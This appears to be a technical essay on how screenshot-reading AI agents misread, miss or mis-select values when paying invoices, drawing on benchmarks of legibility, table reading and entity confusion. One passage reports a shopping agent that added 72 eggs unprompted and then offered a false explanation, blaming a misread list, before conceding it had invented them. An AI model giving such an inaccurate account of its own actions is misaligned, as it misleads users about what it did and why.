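| Display set to 1280×720 | 14 pixels | 1,196 | 0.5 cents | About a ninth as much content fits |
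| Zoom on a 967×322 region | 14 pixels | 420 extra | 0.2 cents extra | Another picture to request and read |

A smaller display gives the model larger digits for fewer tokens. GPT-6 Astra at "original" detail also uses fewer tokens on the smaller display, 2,448 for 1920×1080 compared with 9,792 for 4K, though it keeps a 14-pixel digit at its full height on both. If an agent has its own virtual display, there is little reason to make it 4K.

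Anthropic recommends starting at 1280×720 in general and at 1920×1080 for Opus 4.7, and advises against going below 960×540. A small display shows less of the page, so the agent has to scroll more, and each scroll adds an action and usually another screenshot. Columns may also become too narrow for their contents.

Enlarging the text in the application suits a person's own computer, where nobody wants to change the display for the agent. Anthropic also advises this for Claude Code, where the screenshot size is fixed, and OpenAI recommends enlarging small text.

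Cropping works when the developer knows where the values will be, as on a payment page whose layout never changes. It saves tokens and leaves more pixels for each character. But a crop can cut off the label showing whether £1,480.00 is the total or the balance still owed, and Anthropic warns against removing important context just to enlarge the text.

Heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, especially if several programs compress the screenshot in turn. PNG files keep every pixel unchanged, so they are safer for a screen full of figures.

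Anthropic found that splitting a screenshot into smaller tiles didn't make clicks more accurate, and that the choice of resizing method made no difference. OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier version of its guide, said that "original" detail improves click accuracy. These findings all concern clicks and may not apply to reading. A model can click the middle of a blurred button but can't recover a blurred digit, so tiles might still help with reading.

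### Text that the picture leaves out

More pixels can't help if the screen doesn't show the whole value. Several kinds of missing text can affect a payment.

A narrow column can cut off part of a number without any obvious sign. If the column hides the left edge of £1,480.00, the model may see 480.00, which is a plausible amount. A missing currency sign, or a digit that touches the edge of its cell, suggests that part of the number is hidden. The agent should widen the column or open the invoice, where the amount has more room.

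An ellipsis shows that text is missing, but the missing text may be the only part that distinguishes two names. "Marlow Joinery Ltd" and "Marlow Joiners Ltd" are identical for their first 13 characters, so a list that shortens both to "Marlow Joi…" displays the same text twice. A model that has just read an instruction to pay Marlow Joinery is likely to read either row as Marlow Joinery. Zooming in doesn't reveal the missing letters. The agent has to widen the column, hover over the name if the program then displays it in full, or open the record. Until it has done one of these, it should treat the name as unread.

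Values can also be below the visible part of the page. An invoice may show a subtotal on the first screen and the total, with tax, on the next. A list may include a second Marlow bill further down. Typical signs of more content are a scroll bar that hasn't reached the end, a half-visible last row, or a line such as "1–20 of 43". The agent should scroll until it reaches the end of the list or the line labelled as the total. If scrolling has no effect, Anthropic suggests using keys such as Page Down. The agent should also scroll wide tables sideways, because the currency or due date may be in a column beyond the right-hand edge.

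A screenshot can miss text that is visible on the monitor. Anthropic notes that some drop-down menus belong to the operating system rather than the web page, so a screenshot of the page alone leaves them out. When the agent clicks on such a list of payees, nothing seems to happen. If it then guesses where the right name is, it may select the wrong one. Choosing with the keyboard is safer, provided the agent then reads the selected name on the page. Capturing the whole desktop instead of the browser page would also show the menu.

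### Text that is out of date

A legible and complete value can still be stale. Suppose the agent is ordering the doors and changes the quantity from 7 to 8. The page briefly shows 8 doors with the old total of £1,295.00 before updating the total to £1,480.00. If the agent captures the screen before the update, the model will correctly read a total that is out of date.

Here the screenshot contains a clue, since 8 doors at £185.00 don't come to £1,295.00. A spinner or a greyed-out figure would also be a clue. Often there is no sign, for instance when a supplier adds a delivery charge while the agent is working in another window.

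Batches of actions make a stale screenshot more likely, because the application may take the final screenshot before the page has finished updating. Anthropic's sample code pauses for half a second after a click, and its tool has a wait action for slow applications. A fixed pause is only a guess about how long the page needs. An application could instead wait until the loading spinner disappears, or take two screenshots a second apart and continue only if they show the same total. Matching screenshots can still be stale if the server is slow.

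OpenAI recommends giving the model a current screenshot whenever the state of the screen is unknown, and another after each short group of actions. If a total may change after the agent reads it, the agent needs a new screenshot shortly before it pays. Anthropic suggests recording the time of each screenshot, which helps show how old a reading is. Even with these precautions, the page can still change between the last screenshot and the agent's next action.

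### How agents cope with degraded screens

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested how well agents work on interfaces in poor condition in *RealGUINoise* (September 2026). They ran 207 tasks, 172 on copies of real websites and 35 in Android apps, each with and without added "noise". The 42 kinds of noise fall into four groups. One group, visual noise, includes small type, low-contrast colours, squeezed letters and lines, text shadows, blur, cookie banners, autoplaying videos and pop-ups.

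Of the seven agents, Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the other six ran on GPT-5.5. Each agent had three attempts at a task, with at most ten steps per attempt, and succeeded if at least one attempt worked. GPT-5.5 also judged the results, and in a pilot study it agreed with human judges on task success 94% of the time.

Visual noise reduced the success rate by 16.0%, measured relative to the clean version, so an agent that solved 50 of 100 tasks would now solve 42. The agents varied widely:

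| Agent | What it receives | Relative drop under visual noise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Text from its tools, no images | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshots only | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshots only | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshots, text from OCR, and icons | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Labelled screenshots and text of page elements | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshots and the page's structure | 41.4% |
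| AppAgent | Labelled screenshots and the app's structure | 62.5% |

The two agents that work only from screenshots coped fairly well, losing 7% to 10% of their successes. The results don't show that small or cramped text caused this loss, since OpenManus received no images and still lost 6.2%. Pop-ups and banners may account for much of the drop. Wu and colleagues don't give separate figures for small type or tight spacing, but they mention that blurred, greyscale pages had almost no effect on success.

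Temporal noise, which includes slow loading, sudden redirects and incoming calls, caused a drop of 35.3%, a larger drop than visual noise caused. This fits the concern about stale screens, since Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can recognise everything on the current page and still act on an outdated idea of the task. But temporal noise also includes pages that never load, which stop an agent without misleading it about any value.

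The scoring is also too lenient for payments. An agent that orders the wrong quantity twice and the right one on its third attempt counts as successful, even though a firm would have placed three orders. A firm needs to know how often the agent gets the value wrong on its first attempt, at each text size.

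## Measuring how often a model misreads, and training it to misread less

The firm in the Marlow example can find this out by testing its agent on screens whose values it already knows.

### Building the test

The test needs screenshots from the programs the agent will use, together with the correct values. For this firm, that means screenshots of its list of unpaid bills, a sample of invoices and the bank's payment page. The correct values should come from a source other than the screenshots, such as an export from the accounting software. If a person copies them from the screenshots, any misreadings end up in the answer key.

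The model should receive each screenshot as it would in deployment, with the same display size, downscaling and instructions. Good results on full-size screenshots are weak evidence that the agent will read accurately if it normally receives them at 37% of that size.

Each value should count as right or wrong as a whole. Character error rate is too lenient here, since £1,430.00 for £1,480.00 still has eight of the nine characters right. Exact match is stricter, but the firm has to decide what "the same value" means for each type:

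| Type of value | Counts as right | Counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The same number and currency, so "1480 GBP" matches "£1,480.00" | Any different digit, a lost minus sign, another currency |
| Date | The same day of the calendar | 2 June for 06/02/2027 on a British invoice, even if the model copied every character |
| Account number | The same digits, ignoring spaces and hyphens | A changed, missing or swapped digit |
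| Email address | The same characters, ignoring capitals | michael@ for micheal@ |
| Company name | The same name, with "Limited" accepted for "Ltd" | Marlow Joiners for Marlow Joinery |
| Quantity | The same number and unit | 8 boxes for 8 doors |

Evaluators should settle their scoring rule before they see any results. Xu and Wang, while choosing a small model to read phone screenshots, revised theirs twice after seeing some of the results. On the same runs, the estimated loss in task success from the model's misreadings went from 26.4 percentage points to 43.1, and then to 30.6.

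The firm should also sort the wrong answers by type, because they have different remedies. The model may return text that the screen doesn't show, which a sharper picture or a better reader might fix. It may miss a value that is in plain view. It may correctly read another supplier's amount, which is a wrong-entry error and may have nothing to do with legibility. Or it may answer that it can't read the value, in which case someone at the firm has to answer a question but no money is lost.

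The list of unpaid bills makes misreadings and wrong-entry errors hard to tell apart. If the model answers £1,430.00, it may have misread an 8 as a 3, or it may have read the amount owed to Marlow Joiners. The firm can tell which happened by changing the Joiners bill to £2,615.00 in a test copy of the list. An answer of £1,430.00 is then almost certainly a misreading, and £2,615.00 a wrong-entry error. Asking the model where on the screen it found the amount also helps, though its answer isn't proof. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, describes a case in which a correct answer came with a pointer to the wrong place.

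Some apparent errors come from the answer key. For screenshots from real Android apps, Xu and Wang took the correct text from the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that apps supply for assistive software. In 63% of the cases where the model seemed to have missed a piece of text, it had read the text correctly, but the tree gave that text a box of a different width. So someone should check the failures, or at least a sample of them, by hand.

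Difficult cases belong in a separate set, which might include a contact called Micheal, an invoice with an unlisted discount and a column too narrow for its figures. FaithC4 similarly used altered words to expose rewriting that would go unnoticed on ordinary pages. If the firm mixes such cases into its ordinary sample, the error rate will depend mostly on how many it happened to include.

### How many readings are enough

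A payment depends on several values, so small error rates add up. Suppose the agent has to read the payee, the account number, the amount, the due date and the invoice number, and reads each of them correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951,

or about 95%. Roughly one payment in 20 contains a wrong value. To get 99% of payments entirely right, the agent would have to read each value correctly 99.8% of the time.

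Real errors may cluster. A blurred invoice could spoil several values at once, so the same number of misreadings would affect fewer payments. If all five values always went wrong together, only 1% of payments would contain an error. The assumed 99% accuracy is not pessimistic, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.6% of the numbers right in the FinCriticalED test of financial documents.

Showing that an error rate is low takes many readings. Suppose the agent reads 300 amounts without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result makes rates well above 1% implausible, but it can't exclude a rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, after n readings without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. Lowering that limit to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 readings without an error. A single mistake in 300 readings raises the limit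 from 1% to about 1.6%.

The same rule helps in judging other people's results. In the Coati project's test on phone screens, PP-OCR matched all 96 phrases, but that result is still consistent with a true error rate of about 3%.

Testing whole payments gives the firm a tighter limit on faulty payments than testing each type of value separately, for the same number of readings. Suppose the agent makes no errors in five separate tests of 300 readings, one for each type of value. In the worst case, it could still get about 5% of payments wrong. If the firm instead tests 300 whole payments and counts a payment as right only when all five values are right, a result with no errors limits the share of faulty payments to about 1%.

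These calculations assume that every reading is an independent trial. Ten readings of each of 30 screens don't make 300 independent trials, because a model that misreads something once tends to misread it again. In the worst case the firm has only 30 trials, and the limit rises to almost 10%. Repeated readings are still useful because they reveal values that the model reads inconsistently. When the model in Xu and Wang's study read the same screen twice, the contents of its two lists differed in 30.7% of cases.

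### What published scores measure

Published benchmarks cost the firm nothing, but few of them isolate the reading of values.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of everyday reliability, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related questions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. The best score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

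Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. An agent that misreads an amount may therefore gain little from thinking longer about the same image.

However, the exam is too hard and too broad to be a good measure of reading. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries, so these models probably make fewer errors on ordinary material. Visual perception also includes much more than reading text. One question asks how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which a model could get wrong even if it read every word correctly.

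The available figures for text on real interfaces come from small tests, such as Coati's 96 phrases, or from weak models. In Xu and Wang's Android test, a small model got 36.7% of screen elements wrong, or about 26.5% after allowing for the mismatched boxes. A firm can't use either result to work out how often GPT-6.2 Astra would misread an amount on its bank's payment page.

Failure rates for whole tasks measure misreading even less directly. In November, Visa (2026) announced that AI models had failed 42.8% of the runs in its new shopping benchmark, which tested 22 models on 15 challenges, such as buying a TV, a laptop or a personal care appliance. The best models passed 82.2% of their attempts and the worst 28.9%.

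Most of the difficulty was in finding out what the shopper wanted. In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, Roberts (2026) explains that another AI agent played the shopper and volunteered only some of its needs. It might need a TV with Dolby Vision that worked with a child's games console and came with a 30-day return window, but mention only part of this, so the model had to ask about the rest. Visa also required the model to learn enough to justify its choice, so a lucky guess didn't count, and to buy nothing if no product met the shopper's needs. A model could therefore fail by asking too few questions even if it read every price and specification correctly.

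A figure for "misreading" may have little to do with text. *TuringSpace* (2026), which tests models on interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots, attributes 57.1% of the leading models' failures to misreading the screenshot, mainly because the models misjudged depth in a three-dimensional scene. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* reports "visual state misunderstanding" in 73.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's failures on OSWorld. That label includes errors such as believing that a closed menu is open. A language model assigned the labels, and a single failure could have several.

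An agent's own account of a mistake is even weaker evidence. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs because his agent had put four cartons of 18 in his shopping cart. Asked why, the agent found no note explaining the number, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of Smith's shopping list. Smith replied that the list had no line for eggs, and the agent conceded that it had added them for no reason.

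The agent therefore seems to have invented the value for the eggs rather than misread it. Smith could tell because he knew what was on the list. With a long invoice from last month, the firm would need the saved picture to rule out the agent's explanation. According to the agent, Smith had checked out the cart himself, so he missed the four cartons too.

### Misreadings that recur

Xu and Wang measured how misreadings affect an agent by splitting it into two models. The first, which they call the reader, turns each screenshot into a list of the texts, icons, input fields and switches on the screen. The second, the policy, chooses the next action from that list, without access to the screenshot. The reader was Qwen3-VL-4B, working from half-size screenshots, and the policy was Qwen3-8B, a language model that had learned its tasks entirely from text.

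The tasks ran on MobileGym, a platform with simulated versions of Chinese-language apps such as WeChat and Alipay. MobileGym can generate a correct list for every screen, so the researchers could run the same policy with and without the reader's errors. They used 348 new tasks of 29 familiar kinds, such as deleting an alarm. The policy completed 87.5% of them with correct lists and 43.0% with the reader's lists.

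This gap came partly from wrong content and partly from the unusual order in which the reader listed elements, which led the policy to make mistakes. In simulations with an earlier version of the policy, the order alone lowered task success by 21.8 points and misreadings alone lowered it by 47.0. The losses overlapped, so the combined loss was less than their sum.

The effect varied enormously from task to task. These are some of the tasks that involve looking up a value, with 24 attempts at each in every column:

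| Task | Success with correct lists | Success with the reader's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Check the balance in Alipay | 100% | 95.8% |
| Check the user's personal meeting-room number | 100% | 33.3% |
| Check the default passenger's name in a railway app | 100% | 12.5% |
| Check a book's rating | 100% | 12.5% |
| Send the month's Alipay spending over WeChat | 50.0% | 0% |

Performance hardly dropped on checking a balance, the task closest to reading an invoice total. A failure on the other tasks doesn't necessarily mean the reader got the value wrong, because it may have missed a button before reaching the value.

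On a separate set of 1,007 screenshots, the reader got 25.6% of the elements wrong. It missed 8,514, gave the wrong text for 1,297, and gave the wrong state for 74, for example by listing a switch as off when it was on.

These misreadings were mostly systematic. Xu and Wang found that when the reader misread an element in one run, it misread that element again in another run 73.2% of the time, compared with 30.9% if errors had occurred independently at the same rate. When it misread the same piece of text in two runs, it produced the same wrong text in 98.9% of cases, compared with 45.6% for errors drawn at random from its usual mistakes.

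The pattern held for the other readers they tried, though not equally strongly:

| Reader | Misread again in another run | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, with some randomness in its output | 61.1% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, full-size screenshots | 77.7% | 24.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.7% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, real Android apps | 58.3% | 34.8% |

(InternVL3-8B missed most elements, so even chance errors would often have recurred.)

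Simulated apps probably exaggerate how often misreadings recur. MobileGym draws a given screen identically each time, so a model will tend to repeat the same mistake. The smaller margin on real Android apps fits this explanation, but misreadings still recurred there much more often than chance would predict.

An average error rate can hide a predictable loss for the firm. An agent that misreads 1% of amounts might read 99 suppliers' invoices correctly every month and get the hundredth wrong every time. The test should therefore record which element the agent misread and on which screen. Xu and Wang found that, on new tasks, 93.2% of the reader's errors fell on elements it had misread before, although those elements made up only 36% of what it read. Because misreadings recur, a second reading of the same screen is also a less reliable check than it seems.

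### Retraining the reader

Errors that recur in the same places should be easier to remove by training. Xu and Wang paired each of 2,004 screenshots from the simulated apps with its correct list and trained the reader to produce that list. Training took 93 minutes on one GPU, and they did not change the policy.

With the retrained reader, the agent completed 80.9% of the tasks. Spending a similar number of screenshots on training the policy gave 55.6%.

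| What the researchers changed | Screenshots used | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 43.0% |
| A reader twice the size, with full-size screenshots | 0 | 48.9% |
| Policy practised on text with random reading errors added | about 2,000 | 52.0% |
| Policy practised on the reader's lists | about 2,000 | 55.6% |
| Policy adapted with the same labelled screenshots | about 2,000 | 67.2% |
| Reader retrained | 500 | 63.4% |
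| Reader retrained | about 2,000 | 80.9% |

It makes sense that the reader benefits more from training than the policy. A policy can learn to work around some errors, but it can't click a button that is missing from its list. Training the reader also makes fuller use of each screenshot, because every element on it is a training example. A policy that learns from its own attempts gets examples only from the successful ones, and the first round of this study produced only 41.

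Adding random errors to the policy's training produced no measurable improvement over training it on the reader's real output. The added errors matched the reader's error rates but fell in different places each time, while the reader's real errors recurred on the same elements.

The retrained reader got 1.56% of elements wrong on the separate set of screenshots, down from 25.6%. Wrong texts fell from 1,297 to 225 and missed elements from 8,514 to 372. Training left the vision encoder unchanged and still used half-size pictures, so those pictures must already have contained enough information to read most elements. Larger pictures didn't help the bigger, untrained reader, which got 17.5% of elements wrong at full size and 15.6% at half size. Phone apps tend to use fairly large text, so these results may not apply to a shrunken 4K desktop.

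The 80.9% comes from the best of three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The other two gave 76.3% and 73.9%, which are still far above 55.6%.

It is less certain how much of this would carry over to the firm's agent. Xu and Wang chose a cheap reader whose errors did enough damage to leave a gap worth studying, so a stronger model would have less to gain. The simulated apps also made the job easier, because more than a third of the screens in the final test were identical to screens from the training set. Without any training, a simple program reached 69.4% by looking up the stored list for those screens and using the old reader's list, in a tidier order, for the rest.

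Retraining worked less well for new apps. When the researchers left WeChat or Clock out of the training set, the reader's error rate on the missing app still fell from 26.3% to 7.6%. But the agent didn't measurably improve at tasks in those apps, completing 70.4% with the retrained reader and 73.6% with the original. On real Android apps, retraining reduced errors only from 36.7% to 27.5%, and it didn't reduce them at all in apps missing from the training set.

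This suggests that retraining suits the bank's payment page and the firm's own accounting program, which look much the same every day. It suits supplier invoices less well, since each new supplier brings a new layout. The firm would also need a model that it can retrain. If it rents a model that can't be retrained, it can still use its list of recurring errors to decide where the agent should zoom in or get the text another way.

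Labels taken from real programs can be incomplete, which can do harm. In one experiment, Xu and Wang deleted a quarter of the elements from the training lists at random. The resulting reader had an error rate of 12.3%, compared with 25.6% for the original, yet task success fell from 43.0% to 22.1%. The reader had apparently learned to leave elements out. It missed 22.5% of those that the policy had used in successful runs, compared with 6.4% for the original reader. The researchers didn't test whether these omissions caused the failures, but the result is a good reason to score the payment's own values instead of everything on the screen.

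### Rewarding a model for leaving a blank

Some characters are illegible, and no amount of training on clear labels will enable a model to recover them. The model should leave a gap for these, but ordinary scoring discourages this. If a correct digit earns one point and a blank or a wrong digit earns nothing, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model trained on that score learns to guess.

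He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, changed the reward. They collected images of identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents, and damaged some of the characters with blur or by covering them up. The collection, KIE-HVQA, has 2,000 training samples and 400 test cases. Its scoring divides characters into three groups:

| Character in the image | What the model should do |
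|---|---|
| Clearly legible | Copy it |
| Partly hidden, but a person could still recognise it | Copy it and mark it as damaged |
| Unrecognisable | Leave a space |

In the researchers' example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered "e" and a completely covered "ti". The right answer includes the "e", with a note that it is damaged, and leaves two spaces for the "ti", even though any reader of English could fill in the missing letters.

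The training began with worked examples of reasoning about damaged text. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. The training method compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a coffee stain covers the 8 in £1,480.00, and the model produces four answers, of which two leave a space for the digit, one guesses 8 and one guesses 3. With an invented reward of 1 for a space and 0 for a guess, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. The two answers with a space get an advantage of +1, and both guesses get −1, even though 8 is correct.

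That is the right lesson for payments. The agent may well be able to work out the missing 8 from the price of the doors, but it should present the 8 as a calculation that someone can check, not as something it saw.

The trained model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points on the test's measure of accuracy without made-up text. He, Zhang and colleagues report no significant loss on standard tasks. The result is encouraging but early. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and the smaller model had trained on the same kind of damage as in the test. AI models also helped decide which characters were still visible, so the answer key may contain errors. The test also used documents with easily visible damage, whereas a column that hides the first digit of an amount leaves no such sign that something is missing.

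Telling a model to mark what it can't read seems unreliable, judging by the invented words in the Uruguayan transcripts. Another approach is to look for warning signs inside the model before it answers. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested four openly available models on pictures of subjects such as landmarks, logos and animals. They degraded some pictures step by step until a model no longer recognised the subject. They then trained small classifiers on the models' internal vectors to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would fail because of the picture or because it lacked a fact. Using that prediction to choose a remedy, such as repairing the image, raised the accuracy of the final answers by 31 to 39 points.

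In an agent, a warning from Vo and colleagues' method could trigger a zoom before the model commits to a digit. But they didn't test the method on text, so it's unknown whether it would work for a single faint 8. It also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an API don't usually give.

The firm can measure the same ability in its own test by covering a digit on some of the screenshots. It should count how often the agent leaves the value blank when a digit is covered, how often it guesses instead, and how often it leaves a legible value blank. An agent that leaves 3% of legible amounts blank and misreads 0.1% will ask more questions than one that leaves none blank and misreads 1%, but over 1,000 payments it will send about one wrong amount instead of ten.

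## Choosing the right entry among similar ones

An agent can choose the wrong entry even when it reads the screen correctly, and this may be a more common problem than misreading. In the failed office tasks that Hu and colleagues traced, more failures began with the wrong records, objects or time range than with a missed or misread detail.

Sometimes the agent reads the wrong cell in a table. When looking for Marlow Joinery's amount, it takes £1,430.00 from the neighbouring row or the pre-tax amount from the column beside the total. A clearer layout helps with this kind of error. At other times the agent reads the table correctly but chooses the wrong company. It decides that "Marlow" means Marlow Joiners Ltd, then copies that company's details perfectly. In this case, it needs more information about which company the user meant.

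### Losing the row or the column

In a picture of a table, alignment is often the only thing that connects a supplier's name to the amount it is owed, so the model has to follow the row across from the name and the column down from the heading.

Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested models in *TABVERSE* with 700 questions about 629 tables from five existing collections. The models received each table as an image and as text in three formats. Gemini-3-Flash answered about 65% of the questions correctly from images, and GPT-5.2 about 55%. These scores understate how well the two models read ordinary tables, because half the questions were ones they had got right in at most three of six trial answers.

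Ahsan and colleagues report that when a question asked for a single value, many of the wrong answers came from the right column but the wrong row, though they don't give a number. In the list of bills, this error would produce another supplier's amount.

The researchers also asked about the structure of the tables. GPT-5.2 correctly named the column at a given position in at least 93% of the images, but correctly listed the contents of a given row in at most 5%. Gemini-3-Flash counted the columns correctly in at least 94% of the images and the rows in at most 6.5%.

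Much of this gap arises because the answer key excluded the header when numbering rows, while the models often counted it as the first row. Models that did this counted 11 rows in a 10-row table and often returned the row above the one requested. When the researchers removed the numbering rules from the prompt, GPT-5.2's score for finding the value at a given position rose by 52.7 points.

The results for text also suggest that poor vision isn't the main cause. GPT-5.2 retrieved 84.4% of rows correctly from HTML, which marks header cells as headers, but only 3.5% from LaTeX, which doesn't. The scoring also made rows look harder than columns, because a model had to list every cell of a row in a fixed format but only had to give the heading of a column.

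The header problem still matters for payments. In an alphabetical list, Marlow Joiners comes directly above Marlow Joinery, so an agent that is off by one row pays the wrong company. This could happen if the user says "pay the third bill", or if the agent notes that the bill is "in row 3" and later counts differently. Positions also change when the list is re-sorted. The agent should identify a row by its contents, such as the invoice number.

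*VITAB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite weakness. Models were given a question about a table and its correct answer, then asked which cells supported that answer. The 200 tables had rows and columns labelled as in a spreadsheet. When the tables were images, four small models with about 4 billion parameters each found the right row 61.0% of the time on average, but the right column only 44.2%. They gave exactly the right cells 33.9% of the time.

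Alqurnawi and colleagues suggest that rows are easier because each one describes a complete thing, such as a person or a transaction, while a column stands for an abstract property. The choice of tables probably matters too, because theirs came from a collection of hierarchical tables, in which finding a column can mean combining several levels of headings. With the printed labels, the models also didn't have to count rows.

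Whether an agent is more likely to pick the wrong row or the wrong amount therefore seems to depend on the table. A list of unpaid bills has a few clearly titled columns and many similar rows, so the agent is probably more likely to pick the wrong row. An invoice has only one supplier but may show a net amount, tax, a total and a balance due, so the agent is more likely to take the wrong amount from the right document.

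Asking the model whether it is sure it chose the right row doesn't help much. In the same study, the models' stated certainty about their answers on images averaged 81%, more than twice their accuracy. With the simplest prompt, Molmo2's stated certainty averaged 96%, while its accuracy was 33.6%.

In *MERIT*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared how often a model misreads a table with how often it loses its place. They put 1,495 questions about table images and another 486 about cell colours to Qwen3-VL-8B, and sorted its errors by cause. They did the same with a version of the model that they had trained on tables.

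| Cause of the error | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right cells, but a wrong calculation, comparison or inference | 199 | 133 |
| Colour ignored or misidentified | 83 | 68 |
| Cell contents misread or missed | 57 | 42 |
| Value taken from the wrong row, column or heading | 27 | 18 |
| Question misunderstood | 39 | 29 |
| Total | 405 | 290 |

The original model misread or missed cells about twice as often as it took a value from the wrong place. This ratio is approximate because a language model classified most of the errors.

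Missing a cell can also lead an agent to choose the wrong entry. In one of the study's examples, the model overlooked the row for the Discovery Channel and concluded that the table didn't list the value it needed. If an agent overlooks Marlow Joinery's row in a list that also has a bill from another company called Marlow, it may choose that bill instead.

The training included about 34,000 exercises in which the model gave the contents of a position or the position of a value. Jiang and colleagues also taught the model to cite the row, column and value of every cell it used, and then rewarded it for correct citations. Location errors fell by a third. Rewarding citations raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on average compared with rewarding the final answer alone. Citations are still useful for a payment, because someone can check whether the cited row belongs to Marlow Joinery.

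### Confusing people, companies and records

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) examines how agents choose the wrong target. The agents in the study used software tools instead of screenshots and received names, email addresses, dates and account numbers as text, so they couldn't misread a blurred name or lose their place in a screenshot.

The researchers wrote 60 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. They ran each task with five models, including Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and six ways of organising the agent's work, for 1,800 runs in all.

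The agents chose the right kind of action in every run, such as sending an email when the task called for one. But with the four methods that required them to act, they acted on the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. The error rate depended heavily on why the request was ambiguous. The table shows the results for the simplest method, with examples adapted to the firm.

| Type of ambiguity | Example | Wrong target |
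|---|---|---|
| None | Only one supplier is called Marlow | 0% |
| Shared name | Two contacts are called Micheal | 20% |
| Document versions | An invoice and its corrected version | 0% |
| Time | January's and February's bills from one supplier | 100% |
| Similar accounts | A company and its subsidiary | 0% |
| Near-duplicates | Two records with almost the same title | 0% |
| Several systems | One project name appears in both email and accounts | 20% |
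| True ambiguity | "Pay the Marlow bill", with two unpaid | 100% |

The 100% error rate for true ambiguity follows largely from the rules of the test. The agent had to act, and any action counted as wrong because the request didn't identify a single target. The errors over time are more informative because those tasks had a right answer. Agents asked to move a launch event typically moved an internal meeting about the launch instead.

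The published percentages imply that these two types made up 13 of the 60 tasks but produced about five-sixths of the wrong actions. The overall rate of 26% therefore depends mostly on how many such tasks the researchers included, and it doesn't measure how often agents choose the wrong target in ordinary work.

The agents made no errors with similar accounts or near-duplicates, the types of case most like the two Marlow companies. In *CLASHarness* (October 2026), most models also messaged the right person when the names were distinct. If the user gives the full name and the agent can read it, a capable model will probably tell Joinery from Joiners.

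The danger is greater when the user writes only "Marlow", when a narrow column shortens both names to "Marlow Joi…", or when the model changes an unusual name to a more common one.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri also graded actions by the harm of choosing the wrong target. They rated reading as low risk and drafting as medium. Sending, sharing and updating were high, and deleting, cancelling and closing were critical. They didn't test payments, which would presumably count as high or critical. The grading suggests that the agent can freely open both Marlow records to compare them, but needs to be sure which company is the right one before it pays.

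### Why "pick the best match" hides the error

A simple selection rule scores every candidate on how well it fits the request and picks the one with the highest score. Its flaw is that it always gives an answer, even when two candidates are almost tied.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri propose two conditions that the best candidate has to meet before the agent may act:

best score > τ

best score − second-best score > δ

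The threshold τ rules out weak matches, and the margin δ rules out near-ties. If either condition fails, the agent asks the user or puts the task off. Here is how the rules compare with invented scores, a threshold of 0.7 and a margin of 0.2:

| Situation | Joinery's score | Joiners' score | Best match | Threshold and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay Marlow Joinery for the 8 doors" | 0.97 | 0.15 | Pays Joinery | Pays Joinery |
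| "Pay the Marlow bill" | 0.82 | 0.80 | Pays Joinery | Asks |
| "Pay Marlow Joinery", but the list shows "Marlow Joi…" twice | 0.78 | 0.79 | Pays Joiners | Asks |
| "Pay the Marlow bill", but Joinery's row is below the visible part of the list | Not seen | 0.80 | Pays Joiners | Pays Joiners |

If the agent follows the rule "pick the best match", the first two payments look the same in its records, although the second was close to a 50/50 guess. In the third case, the amount, due date and account number all agree because the agent copies them all from Marlow Joiners' record. The payment would even pass a bank's check of the payee's name, since the name and the account belong to the same company.

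The last row shows that the stricter rule can fail when the list of candidates is incomplete, because the margin doesn't account for a rival that the agent hasn't seen.

Two of the six methods in the study let the agent stop instead of guessing. One compared the candidates before acting. The other also required the agent to identify every target the action needed, such as the recipient of an email, and to record the evidence for each choice. Each method had 300 runs.

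| Method | Right target | Wrong target | Asked or put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Act after receiving a list of candidates | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Compare candidates, and stop if unsure | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| The same, with required targets and recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

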